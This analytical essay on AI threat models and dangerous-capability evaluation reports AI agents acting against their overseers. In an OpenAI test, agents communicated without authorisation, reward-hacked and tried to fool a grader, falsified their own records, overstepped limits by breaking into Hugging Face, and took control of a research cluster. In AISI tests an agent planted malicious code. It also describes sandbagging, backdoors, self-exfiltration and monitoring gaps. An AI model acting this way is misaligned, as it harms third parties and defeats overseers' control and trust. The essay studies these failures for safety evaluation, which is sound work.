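By contrast, Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to the capability levels it tests for in September 2025. In the current version, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings, leading to additional harm on a severe scale. Google also calls this level exploratory. It argues that very costly security for the model's files isn't justified because such harm would develop more slowly than other kinds and society can defend itself. Even so, it recommends the same level of security as for models that help with weapons or cyberattacks.

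Google gives no number for "substantially". A half-point shift probably wouldn't count as substantial, though across 10 million users it is the larger harm in the table. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) also includes persuasion and manipulation among the seven areas it assesses, with warning thresholds below the intolerable ones.

### Before release or after it

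The disagreement is partly about which threat each company has in mind. OpenAI's definition emphasises influence operations and election interference, in which somebody uses the model as a tool, while Google's level concerns what a model can do to the person talking to it.

OpenAI's argument is strong for influence operations. A letter to a newspaper is harmless if one citizen sends it and harmful if one office sends 10,000 versions under false names. The difference can be seen in account records but not in any test of the model's writing, so a pre-release test would mostly confirm that the model writes well.

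The argument is weaker when the assistant itself does the persuading. Investigators who look for misuse have nothing to find if every user and business is following the rules. They can see conversations but not how they affect votes, savings or friendships. And if a company publishes a model's files for anyone to download, it can't monitor most of the use, so a test before release is its only chance to find out whether the model can cause this harm.

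The number of participants needed is a weaker objection to testing than it looks. At an assumed $5 per participant, a trial with 160,000 people in each arm would cost $1.6 million, less than the $1.9 million laboratory trial in biology. But it would cover only one model, one question and one country, and Google's results suggest that the findings wouldn't transfer to others. Small trials before release make more sense as a check for a sudden jump in the effect per person, like Google's 610-person comparison of Gemini 3 Pro with its predecessor.

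A company with millions of users can solve the sample size problem after release. It could delay an update for 160,000 randomly chosen users and survey them alongside 160,000 who received it. The company would need people's consent to study their political views or their loneliness, and outsiders would have to trust it to publish unfavorable results about its own product. Users in the two groups would also talk to each other, which would make the comparison less accurate. Releasing the update country by country would capture more of the feedback, but there are too few countries for precise estimates. Google's framework uses monitoring after release in its risk assessments, though it doesn't commit the company to population studies like this.

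Neither company's rules deal with the gradual loss of control over institutions. OpenAI's loss-of-control tiers describe what a model can do, such as evading monitors or acting for long periods without supervision. But an agency can become unable to work without a model even if the model never evades its monitors. To test for that, somebody has to examine the agency, for instance by switching the model off for a day each year and recording which decisions its staff can still make.

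## What do threat models miss, and can open-ended testing find it?

A coverage gap is a way for harm to happen that no threat model, or no test derived from one, addresses. The gradual loss of control over institutions is one example. Better elicitation and more attempts don't close such a gap, because they only improve existing tests.

### How gaps arise

Designers can leave out an actor, as Anthropic did with its own contractors when it rated its biological risk in February.

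A model can also bypass the step that evaluators tested. Barnett and Thiergart point out that failing a proxy task is reassuring only if the model has no other way to do the dangerous task. For example, GPT-6 Astra had poor evasion skills but still succeeded on the Zero Energy network, which was unmonitored.

Testing one model at a time leaves other gaps. A covert reseller of Claude used a competitor's model as a fallback. Anthropic and the competitor could each have tested their own model thoroughly without learning what the reseller's customers could get from the two models together.

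Designers can also misjudge which steps are easy. Many novices in the eight-week laboratory trial made mistakes choosing DNA pieces, a step that designers might have left untested after seeing how well models answered questions about DNA assembly.

Finally, the harm may be of a new kind, which no existing scenario would cover even if someone added the missing actor or step. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face came close to this, because the harm came out of a safety test.

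### Anthropic's eight pathways

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report is the most explicit attempt so far to deal with gaps. Its misalignment section covers catastrophic harm by models that misuse their access to an organisation's systems. Anthropic counts a model's processing as misaligned if it could affect what the model does and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the company's written principles for the model. It lists eight pathways:

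| Pathway | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Diffuse sandbagging | Holds back effort across safety research |
| Targeted undermining | Sabotages particular pieces of safety research |
| Backdoors | Hides flaws in code for later misaligned models to use |
| Data poisoning | Corrupts the data used to train later models |
| Self-exfiltration | Copies itself to outside computers and runs there |
| Rogue internal deployment | Keeps running inside the company without oversight |
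| Other developers | Undermines research at other large AI companies |
| Governments | Undermines decisions in major governments |

Anthropic then divides the total risk into three parts:

total risk = listed pathways + unlisted pathways + deliberately planted misalignment

It argues that each part of the risk is low. Claim 7, "Threat modeling is sufficient", covers unlisted pathways. Anthropic's staff tried to think of every way a misaligned model could cause a catastrophe and came up with the eight listed. They argue that each is unlikely, or that the company would detect it or limit the damage in time. They conclude that other pathways add little risk.

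This rests on having tried hard to think of other pathways, and the people who might have missed one are also the ones estimating how much they missed. Anthropic had named the same eight pathways in an earlier safety report, which SOFX's *Anthropic safety report finds AI model assisted chemical weapon development in testing* covered. A list that doesn't grow under continued scrutiny is somewhat more likely to be complete, but people who work at the same company on the same models will tend to overlook the same things.

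Mowshowitz makes a sharper version of the objection. Machine learning researchers judge a model on held-out data, meaning examples they kept out of its training. He argues that Anthropic's success with eight threats would be evidence about unexpected ones only if the eight had been held out in the same way, so that nobody had planned for them specifically. He also finds that the company tends to take the clearest or strongest form of a threat, show that this form is unlikely, and infer that the whole threat is unlikely. The inference fails if a weaker form is easier to carry out.

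As a company gets better at reducing the risk from the pathways it has listed, more of the remaining risk comes from outside the list. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the eight pathways carry a 1% chance of catastrophe and everything else carries 0.25%. Safeguards designed for the eight cut their risk by 90% and do nothing for the rest. The total falls from 1.25% to 0.35%, and 71% of the remaining risk comes from outside the list. In practice, some safeguards would help with both. Anthropic's monitors, for example, look for deception of users, sabotage of tasks and attempts to avoid observation, as well as for anything that contributes to the eight pathways.

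The sum also leaves out some harm. Anthropic excludes honest mistakes and sloppy code because they don't meet its definition of misalignment, so an accident like CrowdStrike's wouldn't appear in any of the three parts. Hacking also isn't one of the report's main threat models.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the misalignment section for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, but they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Reviewers in that position can criticise the reasoning, but they can't search the company's records for a ninth pathway.

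### What happened at Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI ran its models through ExploitGym, a set of exercises in breaking into software. It wanted to learn what the models could do and what safeguards they would need, so it ran them with reduced safeguards. Each agent had its own sandbox, an isolated virtual computer with no internet access, and was supposed to work alone. But all the agents could install software from one internal server, and they found a way to leave messages for one another there.

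METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents used this message board between 8 and 13 July and sent over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

Many of these agents were stuck on tasks that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), there were 198 such tasks, which made up 22% of the 898 tasks but 93% of the ones that agents discussed on the board.

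Within hours, the agents found a way to cheat by producing the answer to any task. But they had read the published description of the test and believed the grader would also check how they got the answer. OpenAI's version of the grader didn't, so they could have passed by submitting their answers. Instead they spent days on large joint projects to fool the grader. METR thinks they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, not to steal answers. Some recognised that the attack was outside the scope of their task and joined anyway. A few risked failing their own task to run experiments that would give the group information.

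METR found that agents had also falsified parts of their own records in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, always on a small scale. By 19 July, when OpenAI's security monitoring detected something unusual, agents had full administrative control of one of the company's research clusters. Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in three days earlier without knowing that OpenAI's agents were behind it.

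METR's account also has limits. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. They were not asked to examine the earlier incidents in training or the break-in to OpenAI's own systems. Still, OpenAI's account agrees on the main points. OpenAI blames reward hacking (getting a high score in ways the designers didn't intend), persistence at impossible tasks, unauthorised communication, and agents taking on one another's goals.

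### Had anyone predicted it?

Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) quotes an OpenAI spokesperson who called the intrusion "an unprecedented incident", and one of the outside investigators titled an essay about it *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. However, published threat models included parts of the intrusion.

The closest scenario was probably the badly isolated test in Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues' review of Google's safety case. In that test, a researcher gives the model credentials and internet access. OpenAI's agents started with neither and obtained both, largely because each could build on what others had found. Anthropic's April threat model also starts with a model that already has powerful access inside an organisation, but these agents could do little at first except install software.

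Among Anthropic's eight pathways, rogue internal deployment fits the OpenAI incident best, since the agents ended up controlling a cluster without approval. Targeted undermining partly fits, since they falsified records of a safety test. But both pathways describe a model that sets out to evade control or do damage, and these agents were trying to pass a test. Mowshowitz thinks many of the pathways require almost cartoonish villainy compared with what happened at OpenAI, where most of the harm was incidental.

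The four break-ins that Anthropic found in its own records don't fit the list well either. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that Anthropic had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected Claude to the real internet. The break-ins were therefore at least partly a mistake, and Anthropic's threat model excludes mistakes.

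Anthropic drew up its list before July, so the Hugging Face intrusion is close to the held-out case that Mowshowitz asks for, and the list describes it poorly. The intrusion doesn't refute Claim 7, which is about catastrophes, since OpenAI reports that it didn't affect customers' data or the availability of OpenAI's products. But it weakens the inference from having thought hard about threats to having missed few of them. Anthropic seems to have drawn a similar lesson, since it cited the recent incidents when it raised its rating for misalignment.

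There had also been warnings. An agent left the first note for other agents on 12 May, and in late May an OpenAI team noticed messages and forbidden internet access. The people who handled an outage of the shared server in early July did not know what these warnings meant. They rebuilt the server, unintentionally wiping the message board, and restarted the tests. Agents had a new board running by 8 July. Staff might have recognised what they were seeing if they had had a written scenario in which isolated agents cooperate.

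### Testing without a scenario

Exploratory testing is an open-ended search for a model's capabilities, with no threat scenario fixed in advance. Evaluators do it in several ways, with mixed results so far.

The simplest open-ended test is to let experts try whatever they like. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes how OpenAI gave two leading pandemic scientists a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards. They used short, open-ended prompts to see whether it would volunteer sensitive ideas about existing or new biological threats. They judged it weak at this because it struggled to combine known concepts into anything creative. Anthropic had reached a similar view of Claude Mythos 5. OpenAI kept the details secret, since a list of the most promising ideas would help an attacker.

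The exercise simulated an attacker without specialist knowledge looking for ideas, but judging the answers required specialists. A real novice might not recognise a good idea, so a positive result would have overstated the danger from novices. A negative result from only two people, however eminent, leaves many questions unasked.

Unscripted probing has been more productive when aimed at safeguards. Mowshowitz reports that a METR staff member tried to defeat Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several specific weaknesses that were new to the company, though none was as severe as those it already knew about.

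Automated search covers far more ground. In principle, a program could generate thousands of varied tasks and report where a model does unexpectedly well. Anthropic has searched its transcripts in a related way, though it was looking for incidents, not abilities. Its first search, which relied on AI agents, found three break-ins but missed some transcripts of runs with internet access. Staff came across those transcripts, which contained a fourth break-in, only while gathering material for METR.

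Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and had Claude read the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This search found the same four cases and nothing else as severe. The result is fairly strong evidence about break-ins over the internet but much weaker evidence about other kinds of surprise, because Claude read only transcripts with signs of internet access. Anthropic had to decide what to look for to make the search manageable, so the search was partly a threat-model test.

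### Tests of scientific creativity

A threat scenario can't include a dangerous idea that nobody has had yet, so OpenAI has begun to measure whether its models can have new ideas. EUREKA-Bench, whose description Turner quotes from the GPT-6.2 system card, tests whether a model can invent and build a new method for a prediction problem in computational biology, such as how stable a protein is or which bacteria a virus will infect. Evaluators score the method's accuracy on results the model hasn't seen and separately grade its novelty. Both scores are necessary because a model can get high accuracy by copying a standard method, or high novelty by proposing something useless.

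Turner gives the design without any scores, so we can't tell from his account whether GPT-6.2 Astra is creative in this sense. Even a model that scored well on EUREKA-Bench could be as poor at inventing threats as the two scientists found, because a computer can check the answers to these problems but not an idea for a new pathogen.

In a related test, Bio-Probe, a model estimates the probability that an experiment will support a hypothesis. OpenAI used 21 unpublished results from seven academics, so the answers can't have been in the training data. But the sample is small. If each result were a simple yes or no, a model guessing at random would get at least 15 right about 4% of the time.

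The company Sequitur Research ran a test closer to practical work. GPT-6.2 Astra had to plan and carry out several weeks of harmless genetic work on three organisms in a simulated laboratory, without human guidance. OpenAI has no threshold yet for a concerning result.

### Watching real use

People use models in ways that no tester would think of. Studies of real use have already found some of them, including the cases of trained scientists that Anthropic published in September. After July, OpenAI reviewed its training records and found that complex cheating and unauthorised communication had become more frequent during a training run that contributed to the model behind the intrusion.

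This method can find surprising behavior only after it has happened, and it misses anything the monitors don't pass on. Anthropic's staff read only about 50 of the records its monitors flag each week. Automated filtering keeps the number that low by cutting false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two of the company's tests of the system it also discarded most of the genuine cases. Mowshowitz recommends that monitors also flag anything they can't explain, and that every output have at least a small random chance of review. Anthropic's monitoring currently skips steps in which a model uses no tools, although a model could plan something or try to persuade someone in such a step.

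Random sampling is the only one of these searches that doesn't need a theory of where to look, but it is a poor way to find rare events. If one conversation in a million shows a new kind of misuse, reviewers who read 10,000 at random have about a 1% chance of seeing it.

### How the two approaches compare

| | Tests built on a threat model | Exploratory testing |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | High to design, low to run again until models master it | Low to start, high every time, since people must search afresh |
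| Repeatability | Same tasks for every model | Depends on who searches and what they try |
| Ruling a danger out | Possible for the ability tested | Weak, since others might search better |
| Typical blind spot | Whatever the designers left out | Whatever is hard to notice |

SecureBio's work on the same model shows why repeatable tests are useful. SecureBio had already tested earlier models on requests for help in evading the screening of DNA orders, and those models had refused. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early variant of the new model that rarely refused such requests when OpenAI's separate filters were off. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused all of them. An expert exploring freely might have got the same answers from the early variant without realising that earlier models had refused.

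Exploration can also cost more than it seems to. METR's investigators estimate that studying a single incident took about $400,000 of computing, which OpenAI provided free. METR estimates that developing the Virology Capabilities Test, which evaluators can reuse, cost about the same.

Threat modelling and open-ended testing both tend to find what is easy to find. Test designers prefer threats they can score, which is partly why hacking has many more tests than persuasion. Open-ended testers find what they know how to recognise, so the two pandemic scientists would notice a clever idea about viruses, but probably not a clever way to bribe a laboratory technician.

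### Searching better than the attacker

Barnett and Thiergart argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) that to declare a model safe from misuse, evaluators must be better than attackers at finding every way to exploit it. If attackers search better, an evaluation that finds nothing is weak evidence that the model is safe.

Open-ended testing can miss a dangerous use that attackers later find, because attackers may run far more sessions. Suppose each session with the model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of revealing the use. Evaluators who run 500 sessions have a 39% chance of finding it, while attackers who run 10,000 sessions in total are almost certain to find it. For a 95% chance in 500 sessions, each evaluator session would have to be about six times as likely as an attacker's to reveal the use.

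Barnett and Thiergart suggest that evaluators could have an advantage over attackers because they can use a version of the model without safety training and train it further on dangerous tasks, while attackers get only the public version. Evaluators lose this advantage if somebody steals the model's weights, and never have it if the weights are public. Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators can probably outperform amateurs but perhaps not states.

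Their example of a poor search comes from cybersecurity. GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of one kind of software flaw on a benchmark. When another team gave the same model better tools, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them with several attempts. The first result therefore underestimated the model's success rate by a factor of at least 14.

The condition is even harder to meet when the model is the attacker, because evaluators would have to find routes that a model might notice and people wouldn't. The July intrusion supports Barnett and Thiergart, since the agents used weaknesses that OpenAI's engineers hadn't closed and cooperated in a way the engineers hadn't planned for. The intrusion is also a reason to expect a strong model to explore better than a human tester, and to let it search for gaps in a network that really is sealed.

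### Turning a surprise into a test

The two approaches work best in sequence. An explorer finds something odd, a designer works out who could exploit it and how, and evaluators then test every later model for it. OpenAI has done this with the intrusion, and its *GPT-6 Astra* describes a new evaluation that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond its permitted target. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

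That is a large improvement on the behaviour that caused the trouble, but it is less clear how far the improvement extends. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings, and a later revision explains which of the alignment tests OpenAI built after training the model. This matters because a developer can train away one kind of misbehaviour and leave related kinds untouched.

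Tests that find zero failures can also miss rare ones. Zero failures in 1,000 runs are compatible with a true failure rate of about 0.3%. At that failure rate, about 30 of every 10,000 agents would break the rules, and OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in July. A single agent started the main message board, which about 1,200 ended up using.

Threat models can also guide open-ended testing. Evaluators can give an expert the list of steps and ask for a route that skips the hardest one, or for a second AI model that supplies what the first lacks. This finds fewer complete surprises than asking the expert to look for anything alarming, but it targets the two gaps that testers can close most easily. Open-ended search is still necessary for harms that aren't on any list.

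Exploratory results so far have little effect on decisions. For each category of danger, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates the evaluations that bear on a threshold from "additional informational assessments". An odd result that nobody understands should not block a release, but the warnings in May show what can happen when such a result has no consequences. A company could require someone with authority over testing to explain each unexpected finding before the tests resume.

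## How are threat models revised and checked?

A threat model is based on the AI models, prices and defences that existed when it was written, and all three can change within months. Evaluators may then need only a harder test, but if the causal path to harm has changed, the old tests measure the wrong thing.

| What changes | Part of the threat model to revise | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A stronger AI model | Which step is the bottleneck | Once a model writes good plans, laboratory work becomes the main barrier |
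| New tools | Chance of success at a step, with the same model | A cheap harness lets a weaker model finish a network attack |
| Cheaper services | The actor's resources, and how many actors have enough | Falling equipment prices add to the number of people who can afford to try |
| An open-weight release | Counterfactual baseline and developer's safeguards | Anyone can run the model without filters |
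| Changed defences | Chance of getting past a step, or the damage afterwards | DNA suppliers start, or stop, screening orders |
| An incident | Any part, including the list of actors | Agents that no criminal controlled broke into Hugging Face |

Open-weight releases, which let anyone download a model's files, are the easiest change to misread, because they reduce the uplift that later models show while leaving attackers better equipped. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a set of voluntary rules on catastrophic risk, commits the company to acknowledging when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to what other developers' models already make possible. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps to govern the company, must approve any decision to go ahead in which comparison with rivals plays a major role.

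After an incident, investigators need to work out which part of the threat model was wrong. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) uses speed, scale and depth to measure how much AI helped attackers. Greater speed gives defenders less time to respond, and greater scale means more targets. Greater depth can mean that attackers complete steps that used to stop them, which is the clearest sign that a bottleneck has moved.

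Which part of a threat model needs revising also depends on the cause of the incident. The break-ins that Anthropic found in its own test records began with a misconfigured environment, so they call for a change to the assumed defences. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that AISI, by contrast, had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access. The AISI incident is evidence of what the model does once it has access, so it belongs in the description of the actor.

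AISI ran one challenge 122 times with several models, and in ten runs an agent acted against real targets, according to ai.rud.is. One agent tried to slip malicious code into an open-source project and used a second account to make its change look approved. Anthropic raised its misalignment rating after these incidents, although The Next Web quotes the company as saying its arguments "likely still support" the lower rating. The eight pathways in its threat model stayed the same. Raising the rating was reasonable, but evaluators can't tell from it which step to test next.

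### When a laboratory can run itself

Hands-on skill is the barrier that sceptics of written biology tests trust most. Automated equipment could weaken it without making any attacker more skilful.

OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 includes an early test of this, Sequitur Research's simulated genetic work. As Turner quotes the card, the model had to operate instruments, handle samples, recover from mistakes and interpret the data, as well as plan the work. The simulation assumed a well-resourced, advanced facility, so a good result would be much more relevant to a trained team or a customer of an automated laboratory than to someone working in a garage. Simulated samples also fail only in ways the programmers thought of.

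Suppose an attacker has a 50% chance of producing a workable plan and a 1% chance of completing the laboratory work by hand, or 0.5% overall. An automated laboratory would complete the work 60% of the time, but the attacker first has to get past its checks on customers. (All these numbers are invented.)

| Chance of getting past the checks | Success through the automated laboratory | Success by hand |
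|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.3% | 0.5% |
| 5% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| 20% | 6% | 0.5% |

The automated route is better for the attacker once more than about 1 in 60 attempts get past the laboratory's checks on its customers. The main obstacle is then access rather than skill, and another test of whether a chatbot can coach a novice at the bench would not measure access. Evaluators would learn more by testing the laboratory's checks.

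AI doesn't seem to have sped up biotechnology much yet. In its August risk report, Anthropic looked for signs that AI was speeding up fields other than its own. Mowshowitz reports that the company found little effect on the development cycle in biotechnology, because physical steps set the pace and nobody had redesigned the work around AI. A designer could still decide now what would trigger a revision of the threat model. One example is an automated laboratory completing a harmless version of the hard step on real samples, without human help, at a price the assumed attacker could pay.

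### The thresholds Anthropic rewrote

A company can also revise the level of danger at which it promises to act. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report lists new thresholds for novel weapons and automated AI research, both of which the company had already adopted. It changed the weapons threshold on 26 May and the research threshold on 2 April and 8 July. The earlier wording, from February, is in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026).

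| Novel weapons threshold | February wording | Wording since May |
|---|---|---|
| Help from the model | Significantly helps threat actors | Replaces the scarce experts whose absence is the main barrier |
| Attacker | For example, a moderately resourced team with expert backing | A team with, for example, millions of dollars and recent PhDs |
| Potential harm | Far beyond COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |
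| Comparison | None stated | For example, a world with only the best AI models of 2023 |

The new threshold requires more help from the model but less harm than the old one, so a model could cross either without crossing the other. A model that helps a team make a weapon about as destructive as COVID-19 could cross only the new threshold, while one that helps a great deal with a far more destructive weapon, but can't replace a specialist, could cross only the old one.

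The research threshold was originally a model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one. Readers weren't sure whether that meant doubling the pace of progress or researchers' productivity, and in April Anthropic (2026) explained that it meant the pace. Since July, replacing research scientists and engineers company-wide at competitive cost also counts. The pace must double relative to both the expected rate and the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much.

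The July version also specified that an AI speedup doesn't meet the threshold if it only offsets a slowdown from something else. In the policy's example, ordinary progress is equivalent to a ninefold increase in computing power a year, and double that pace is 81-fold, since two ordinary years multiply to 9 × 9. If a chip shortage would cut progress to threefold a year and AI tools brought it back to ninefold, AI would have doubled the pace compared with a world without it, but the threshold wouldn't be met because overall progress would still be ordinary.

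Anthropic's reason is that the threshold should catch the start of runaway self-improvement, and in this case progress would probably continue at a steady rate. That is sensible as long as the slowdown lasts. If the shortage ended and AI still doubled the pace, progress would jump to 81-fold, and Anthropic would be warned only after the acceleration had begun.

### Did Anthropic learn something or move the line?

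The generous reading of the weapons change is that Anthropic learned what it should have been measuring and replaced a vague threshold with one based on a specific bottleneck. It published a marked-up comparison of the two versions and severely restricted biology questions on the public model it released in June. A company that had changed its threshold to avoid the expense of safeguards would be unlikely to do that.

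The case for being suspicious of the change rests partly on its timing. Anthropic changed the wording in May and in June published its assessment of Claude Mythos 5, which it thought could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards. Under the February wording, the model would seem to meet the requirement for help, though not necessarily the one for harm. Anthropic's recommendations for a model that crosses the threshold include security strong enough to stop well-resourced attackers from stealing it, which the company says it doesn't have. If the model had crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have had to admit publicly that it fell short of its own recommendation.

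Timing alone isn't enough to judge whether a revision is justified, because people naturally think hardest about a threshold when a model gets close to it. In 2025, Anthropic also removed sophisticated insiders from the threats covered by its stricter security standard in the same month it first applied that standard. Mowshowitz expects AI companies to change a threshold whenever a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. He accepts that rules sometimes have to become more lenient, but thinks companies should need much stronger reasons than they do now, especially when a model is about to cross a threshold. He also worries that the new weapons wording covers only the replacement of scarce experts, and not other ways a model could help.

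An employee who defended February's rewrite in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy. That rewrite turned some of the company's own commitments into recommendations for the whole industry, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. But being free to revise the policy doesn't explain a particular change. The log's only explanation for changing the weapons threshold is that the new version would "better track the threat model of concern". The July entry on AI research is much better because it gives an argument that outsiders can examine.

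To let outsiders tell whether it reworded a threshold because it learned something or because the change was convenient, a company could record what it observed that made the old wording wrong, when it observed this, which results for its next model it already had by then, and how that model scores under both wordings. It could also keep the old threshold in force until it finished assessing that model. Anthropic has published a log, but not a rating of Mythos 5 under the February wording, and the evidence on the weapons threshold fits either explanation. Meta's record is even less complete, since its change log doesn't mention that it dropped its rule about enabling capabilities.

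### What others need in order to check

Critics can test a threat model only if its designers write down more than the story and the verdict. Here is what a designer might record for the automated laboratory:

| Entry | Example | What a critic can do |
|---|---|---|
| Assumptions | One attacker in 20 gets past the customer checks | Place harmless test orders |
| Sources | Interviews with four laboratory managers in March | Ask other managers, or ask again after a change in the law |
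| Dissent | One manager thinks one in five would get through | Recalculate, which raises the attacker's chance from 1.5% to 6% |
| Excluded scenarios | The laboratory's own staff, who already have access | Show that AI would help staff with a different step |
| Result that would change the conclusion | More than one test order in ten gets through | Run the trial |

Reviewers can start from the list of exclusions. The external reviewers of Google DeepMind's scheming argument had to find the missing pathways themselves. Without the last row, a company can explain away any result.

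Numbers make a threat model's assumptions easier to dispute. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic estimates a 1% to 10% chance that a given threat actor seriously attempts to make a novel biological weapon, a 1% to 10% chance that an attempt succeeds, and a 5% to 20% chance per decade that somebody then uses or accidentally releases the weapon. Multiplied together, these give between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 for each actor. The overall figures he reports, from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, are consistent with about ten such actors.

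Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's estimate of the chance of an attempt is too low for large states that expect to succeed. If three of the ten actors already run programmes that count as attempts, and everything else stays at the top of Anthropic's ranges, the chance of an attack or accident rises from 2% to about 7% per decade. The main question is then whether an existing weapons programme counts as an attempt to make something unprecedented, and intelligence agencies may know part of the answer.

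Anthropic's policy requires each risk report to specify the threats, explain how the company chose them, and describe the evidence and safeguards. It doesn't require the report to include dissent or the result that would change a conclusion. Staff criticism goes to the chief executive, the board and the trust, but not to the public. Anthropic asked Claude to review a draft report and published the review, which is how outsiders learned that senior people had disagreed about raising the misalignment rating.

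### What outside reviewers found

In its May review, METR agreed with Anthropic's February rating of the risk from automated research as "very low", but found that Anthropic's report didn't adequately support that rating. METR would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in the report.

Besides weaknesses in the staff survey, METR identified two gaps in Anthropic's reasoning. First, Anthropic treated AI research as an early proxy for every other dangerous field, but gave no argument that AI would automate its own field first. METR thought this was probably right but suggested evidence that could support it, such as comparing AI with human experts in several fields. Second, Anthropic ruled out only full automation, but progress could still speed up enormously if AI did all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people only chose the direction.

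The August report partly addressed both. It assessed the pace of AI research as well as full automation, and it looked at other fields, though on thin evidence. Its estimate that AI had sped up robotics research by 10% came from one interviewee.

METR agreed with Anthropic's rating partly because people had been using Opus 4.6 for months and nobody had credibly reported that it had automated a risky field. Anthropic couldn't have known this in February, so METR's agreement shows that the rating was probably right, but not that Anthropic had good enough grounds for it at the time.

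METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, examined the August report with much more access to private data. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low. Anthropic had judged that its July models hadn't crossed the early-warning threshold for AI research, but METR thought it plausible that they already had.

That disagreement matters because a model over the research threshold counts as "highly capable", and Anthropic must then get an outside review of any significantly redacted report on it. Anthropic decides whether a model is over the threshold, and its officers, board or trust decide whether the redactions are significant. The trust can also request a review at any time but had not done so for the August report, according to The Next Web. METR's review was useful anyway, but it appeared 113 days after the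 date the report covers, and by then Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5.

Other companies' policies give reviewers less to check. In their December 2025 assessment for the organisation SaferAI, Stelling and colleagues scored 12 developers against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best practices found among the 12 would have scored 54%, so developers could improve considerably without new science.

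Stelling and colleagues want companies to model how each risk leads to harm, and to use that risk model to link measured dangers to required safeguards. For example, if an AI model reaches a certain score on a laboratory test, its filters must stop a certain share of attacks, and the company must explain why the remaining risk is acceptable. No company scored 25% or more for stating how much risk it would accept. Several measure their risk against their competitors', which could let standards slip across the industry.

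These scores measure what companies wrote down, which may be better or worse than what they do. They also predate Anthropic's February rewrite. But under a California law, a large developer may now have to pay up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though it is not yet clear what counts as a violation. It is easier to show that a developer broke a specific promise than a promise to act "as appropriate", so the law could encourage vague commitments unless regulators also require detail.

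### Redacted evidence

Some secrecy is necessary. Nuclear regulators hide the number of attackers that a plant must defeat, and Anthropic withholds the known ways to disable its monitoring so that future models don't learn them from training data. But nuclear regulators have the right to see the whole document, while AI companies mostly choose who sees theirs.

Anthropic's current policy allows redactions for legal reasons, trade secrets, public safety and privacy, and requires the company to disclose that each one exists. At least 200 employees must see the full report. Until July, all staff with regular clearance had to see it.

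How much a reader can learn depends on what the company says about the gap. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's August report lists ten security controls and redacts caveats on six of them without saying which. If the caveats are equally likely to be on any of the ten, there is only a 13% chance that two controls a reader relies on are both free of them. Disclosing only the number of controls with caveats is less useful than naming them, but much more useful than saying nothing.

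The company also withheld a whole incident that Claude, in its review of the draft, considered among the most informative about the models' alignment. Claude thought a more abstract account would have been safe to publish. Claude spent only 24 minutes on the review and was reviewing an assessment of models like itself, so its opinion can't replace an outsider's. But it had access to internal messages, documents and code, and a human reviewer with the same access could check its suggestion.

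Reviewers also face restrictions on what they can publish. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the May review, but it didn't, and it made no redactions. The November review mentions only a right to redact. METR could disclose whether its conclusions depended on anything removed, as it did for its October assessment, so readers can tell when they are taking METR's word.

### Predictions as a check

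A rating such as "low" is hard to prove wrong, since a year without a catastrophe is compatible with almost any small risk. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published in October 2026 by researchers including Stephen Casper, offers another way to check a threat model. In a pre-mortem, people imagine that a failure has already happened and work out how. Casper and colleagues consider how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute to a first major cyber, biological or chemical attack that uses AI. They end with two hypothetical scenarios and nine falsifiable predictions about how such an attack might happen.

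An attack can show that a threat model predicted the wrong form of attack, but it can't show in the same way that a rating was wrong. If a threat model assumes that attackers will be novices using a chatbot, and the first attack comes from a trained team using a downloaded model, its designers clearly chose the wrong actor and the wrong defence, whatever probability they gave to an attack.

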